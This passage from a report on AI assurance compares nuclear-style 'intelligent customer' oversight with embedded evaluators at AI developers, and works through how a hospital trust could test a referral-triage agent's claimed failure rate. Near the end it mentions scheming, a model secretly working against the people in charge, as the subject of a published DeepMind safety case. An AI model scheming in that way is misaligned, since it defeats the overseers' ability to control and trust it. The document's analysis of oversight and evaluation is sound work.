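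Critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about an unchecked test network might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

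According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

Embedded contractors at a nuclear site do the licensee's own work. Embedded evaluators have almost the opposite job, because they have to remain independent of the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. If this succeeds, outsiders will know much more about Anthropic, but its own staff may know no more than before.

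Some of the work at OpenAI could make the company more competent. Its staff might write better tests after Transluce criticises the current ones. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI will keep the benefit after Goodfire leaves only if those researchers learn to do some of the analysis themselves. As announced, none of the four projects checks the environments that outside firms build for OpenAI's tests.

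### How far the Nimrod comparison goes

Irregular built the tests, so its role was closer to that of BAE Systems, which did the Nimrod analysis, than to that of QinetiQ. QinetiQ was the Nimrod team's independent adviser and signed off work it had not read. Nobody has disclosed any check of the test environments by an independent adviser.

The two cases are more alike in how the parties divided the work. QinetiQ never clarified what its role involved, and Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the machines were online. In both cases the customer had records it could have examined sooner. But BAE Systems deliberately hid unfinished work from the Ministry, while Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection either. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic.

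METR's role at Anthropic is more like QinetiQ's, but METR works on much better terms. QinetiQ advised a customer in a hurry to finish, whereas METR takes no fee and can publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes. The published terms do not mention any power for METR to stop a release, so Anthropic's managers still have to understand a warning and act on it.

<!-- Editor's note, not for print: The remit makes this section the home of the Illinois and California audit laws, but none of the pages supplied covers them, so they are left out and still need sourcing. The pages also did not show whether Meta's retrospective, Irregular's white paper or METR's review of the Anthropic incidents has appeared. -->

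## Applying the intelligent customer test to an AI deployer

A hypothetical hospital trust buys an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text, to handle 20,000 referral messages a month. The agent reads each message, chooses a clinic and decides how long the patient can safely wait. The developer claims that it fails on 0.1 per cent of messages, or 20 a month. A trust with good clinical staff could answer most of the questions that nuclear inspectors ask about bought-in work. It would find the claimed failure rate hardest to check, because testing it takes thousands of trials and the developer may change the model afterwards.

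### The inspector's questions

The table lists the eight questions from ONR's guide as they apply to the trust. Nobody routinely asks a hospital such questions, so the trust's board would have to ask them itself.

| What the inspector asks | A poor answer | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did you decide that you needed outside expertise? | Other trusts were buying an agent | Our staff can judge referrals but can't build or test software, so we also hired a statistician for the trial |
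| How does the work bear on your safety case? | It saves office time | If the agent marks a suspected cancer as routine, treatment could start months late, so our hazard log covers that |
| Where did the specification come from? | The developer's brochure | Clinic staff sorted a month of messages by type and agreed which mistakes count as failures |
| How did you assess the bids? | We compared prices and claimed failure rates | Each bidder's agent processed the same old messages, and clinicians marked the results without knowing whose they were |
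| Why does this developer suit this task? | It has the best-known model | Its agent missed the fewest urgent cases, and it agreed to warn us before updates |
| How do you monitor the effect on safety? | We look into complaints | Clinicians recheck a random sample every week, and a named manager can switch the agent off |
| How did you judge the finished product? | It got 300 messages right, which confirms the claim | We know which failure rates 300 trials can rule out |
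| Can you lead the presentation of the safety case? | The developer's sales team will join us | Our clinical safety officer will present it and explain what would make us stop |

The specification takes more work than it seems, because specialists disagree about what counts as a mistake. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 language models on sorting 20 made-up referrals into five categories of urgency. Four rheumatologists sorted the same referrals first, and all four chose the same category for only half of them. For eight referrals, the agreed answer allowed either of two neighbouring categories. The best models matched the agreed answer on 18 of the 20.

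If the trust counted every disagreement with its specialists as a failure, two misses in 20 would mean 2,000 failures a month, and the specialists would fail often too. The developer's 0.1 per cent presumably covers something narrower, such as messages that the agent loses or sends to the wrong department, but the trust has to ask. The trust itself might count a failure whenever the agent allows a longer wait than any of the trust's specialists would accept. Roberts recorded errors in that direction separately because they can delay urgent treatment, and found them even in otherwise strong models.

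*ClinGuard* (2026) suggests that hospitals assess bids by looking at the rules an agent must follow, the records it keeps and its results in "shadow mode", instead of relying on unverified claims. In shadow mode, the agent processes real messages while staff still make the decisions, so the trust can count the agent's mistakes before any reach a patient.

A board could also test whoever presents the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, devised tests of whether a decision-maker can explain a safety case, reason from it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have not yet tried the tests on anyone. A director could start by asking what happens to urgent referrals if the agent stops working on the Friday before a bank holiday.

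### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the trust picks 300 of its own messages at random, runs them through the agent and finds no failures. An agent that failed on 1 per cent of messages would still have about a one in 20 chance of handling all 300 correctly, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The trust can rule out failure rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. A 1 per cent failure rate would mean 200 failures a month, ten times what the developer claims.

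After *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. To support a claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the trust would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a month at that rate | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.1% has no failures |
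|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 5% |

In the long trial, an agent as good as the developer claims would fail about three times in 3,000 on average, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. So the trust should decide in advance what to do about a few failures. Three failures would match the developer's claim as a best estimate, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.26 per cent, or 52 failures a month. The trust might accept that rate if its staff would catch most of the 52 in time, or it might continue testing.

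If a clinician takes three minutes to check each result, 300 trials take 15 hours and 3,000 take 150, about a month's work for one person, which is expensive but possible. Researchers at a university hospital tested seven models against doctors' decisions for 39,375 emergency patients, and reported in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* that none was suitable for triage without supervision. They used past cases, and the trust could do the same with old referrals that its specialists have already sorted. Some of the specialists' decisions will have been wrong, so someone would have to review the cases where the model and the specialists disagreed.

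The trials also have to be independent. Roberts sensibly ran each referral three times per model to see whether the answers were stable, but 60 runs on 20 letters are not 60 independent trials, because a model that misreads a letter once will probably misread it again. The trust would have a similar problem if 100 of its 300 messages came from one GP practice that uses the same template for everything.

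### When the messages or the model change

If the 300 messages came from the developer's test set, the result might not hold for the trust's own messages, as with the letter summariser and the handwritten scans. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* reports accuracy above 90 per cent on common complaints, but gaps of up to 30–40 per cent for rare kinds of symptom.

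Even a random sample of the trust's own messages can miss a problem. Suppose opticians send 1,000 of the 20,000 messages on a form that the developer never tested, and the agent fails on 2 per cent of these but only 0.1 per cent of the rest. The agent would then fail 39 times a month, nearly twice the claimed number. A random sample of 300 messages would contain about 15 of these forms, and the agent would have a 74 per cent chance of handling all 15 correctly.

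The trust could learn very little from those 15 successes, since they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent on opticians' forms, or 180 failures a month. (The 3/*n* rule gives 20 per cent, because it is slightly too pessimistic for so few trials.) If the trust tested 300 opticians' forms separately and found no failures, it could bring the limit down to 1 per cent, or ten a month, but somebody would first have to know that opticians use a different form.

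An update is a bigger problem, because the trust's results apply only to the model it tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the company behind a model may change it in ways the system owner can't control, so the owner can't assume that the version it assessed will stay in place. If the developer updated the model four times a year and the trust ran 3,000 trials each time, its clinicians would spend 600 hours a year on the checks.

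The trust could save most of that time by keeping the 3,000 messages and the clinicians' verdicts on them. It would run the same messages through each new version, and clinicians would recheck only those whose answers had changed. If 2 per cent of the answers changed, clinicians would have 60 messages to read, which would take three hours. The trust would also have to add recent messages from time to time, or it would be testing the agent on messages from three years ago.

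A supplier can also change the results by changing the prompt (the written instructions that come with each task), even if the model stays the same. When Roberts gave the same 23 models a longer prompt with clear rules and examples, the weaker models largely caught up with the stronger ones. A badly edited prompt could presumably make an agent worse, so the trust's contract should require notice of changes to the prompt as well as the model.

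### The developer as a responsible designer

The developer is in a similar position to a nuclear plant's responsible designer, so the trust could borrow some of the terms that licensees seek. ONR wants the designer to have no conflict of interest with the people who run the plant, and suggests that licensees measure the quality of the designer's advice.

ONR's guide also cites the Health and Safety at Work Act, which requires designers of equipment for use at work to take steps to tell the people they supply about any serious risk they discover. The trust could ask for the same promise in its contract, whether or not that duty would cover an AI agent.

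The trust has much less bargaining power. A reactor designer has few customers and may work with each for decades, while a large AI developer has many and can manage without any one hospital. The trust also has few suppliers to choose from. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats four vendors as representative of the commercial supply of the most advanced models: Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The trust could instead run an openly available model on its own computers and keep the same version for years, but it would need more technical staff.

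A licensee's design authority can refuse a change to the plant, but the trust may be unable to refuse a change to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. If the developer withdraws the old version, the trust can only accept the new one or stop using the agent. The trust also has to compete with developers, who can presumably pay more, for people who understand these systems.

The developer also couldn't explain its design as fully as a reactor designer can. Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover what a large model can do after training it, whereas engineers design a conventional system to a specification. The trust can't inspect the training, and even if it could, it probably wouldn't find out why the agent misreads opticians' forms.

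This matters less for referrals than it would for a reactor, because the trust can try the agent on thousands of messages before relying on it. A licensee can't run a reactor 3,000 times to find out how often it melts down, so it has to rely much more on understanding the design. Trials are a reasonable substitute for that understanding when each failure is small and somebody can spot it, but a poor one when a rare fault could affect thousands of patients at once.

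The trust does know some things that the developer doesn't, including what happens when the agent stops. Sorting 20,000 messages by hand, at three minutes each, takes 1,000 hours a month, or about seven people working full time. If the trust has moved those seven to other jobs, it doesn't have the staff to carry out its plan to "revert to manual triage". The trust also knows whether GPs will telephone when they hear nothing, and whether the clinicians who are supposed to check the urgent referrals actually do.

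### Where the expertise should sit

One view is that each deployer should have its own experts, because each has its own messages, staff and fallback. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes this approach for an agent built into a health record system. The researchers combined controlled experiments, clinicians' feedback and technical monitoring, and concluded that continuous oversight was feasible. But they were reporting on their own framework, and a hospital that can build one is unlikely to be typical.

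Most English hospitals are a long way from this. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS bodies. Of the digital tools they received data for, 17.3 per cent had both the manufacturer's safety case and the hospital's own, and 70.1 per cent had neither. Clinical safety officers typically get only nine to 12 hours of training before they qualify. Some organisations had adopted another's safety case without adapting it. But it is possible to have both safety cases for every tool, as 13 bodies reported they did, including a trust with 50 tools.

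Oskrochi and colleagues also want hospitals to share the work, with a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to exchange assessments. *ClinGuard* proposes a registry from which smaller hospitals could take rules that others have already written for AI agents. If ten trusts each ran 300 clean trials on the same version, they would have 3,000 between them. But the combined result would describe only their average message, and a trust that received an unusual number of opticians' forms could still do much worse. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assessing robots and similar systems, warns against pooling evidence without considering how far the results depend on each other.

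The health service has already had trouble with central approval. According to *Adoption of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, NHS England suspended its library of recommended health apps after concerns about data security and a lack of evidence for the apps. A central body's mistakes reach every hospital that relies on it, so each trust would still need somebody who can question that body's advice.

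A state institute could hire specialists whom no single hospital could afford. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and others building the capacity to evaluate AI before requiring developers to submit to evaluation. Without that requirement, an institute depends on developers' cooperation. It would probably also spend its time on cyberattacks and weapons, so somebody else would have to check the referral letters.

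Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine developers, with access to confidential information. Deployers could then rely on shared audits instead of each evaluating the most advanced systems alone. A hospital would learn things from these audits that it can't find out itself, such as whether the developer follows its own safety procedures. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have a stake in the proposal, but that doesn't make it wrong.

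Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the main objections to their plan. They say that it doesn't cover companies that only deploy AI, that risky uses also need their own assessments, and that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), practitioners and experts described current practice as ad hoc and specific to each use, which would make it hard for a hospital to compare audits.

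The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) raises the more basic objection that people routinely treat today's methods of checking AI as more conclusive than they are. This applies to both auditors and developers, but less to the trust's own trial, which measures only how often the agent gets ordinary messages wrong.

The developer knows the model best, though hardly anyone argues that deployers should simply trust it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that the developer itself write the safety case for releasing a model, because it takes responsibility for the release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of 20 organisations in which few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what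 happened in practice.

Barrett and colleagues tried to use a developer's safety case as a customer would. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that made robots to work alongside people and wanted an AI agent to write its software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which roughly means secretly working against the people in charge. RobotCorp couldn't rely on that case, because it covered Google's internal use and assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model.

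The two companies also had very different ideas of harm. The reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. RobotCorp ended up designing its own controls and postponing the decision to deploy. This was a 12-week role-playing exercise, so it can't show how often real customers have this problem, but the mismatch was in the published safety case itself.

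Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety case for the model as a component and to state the conditions under which its claims hold, as suppliers of railway and car parts do. For the referral agent, the developer might state that the 0.1 per cent figure applies only to typed letters from GPs, when the trust uses one named version of the model and a clinician checks every urgent case. The trust would still have to notice that it receives 1,000 forms a month from opticians, which that figure does not cover.
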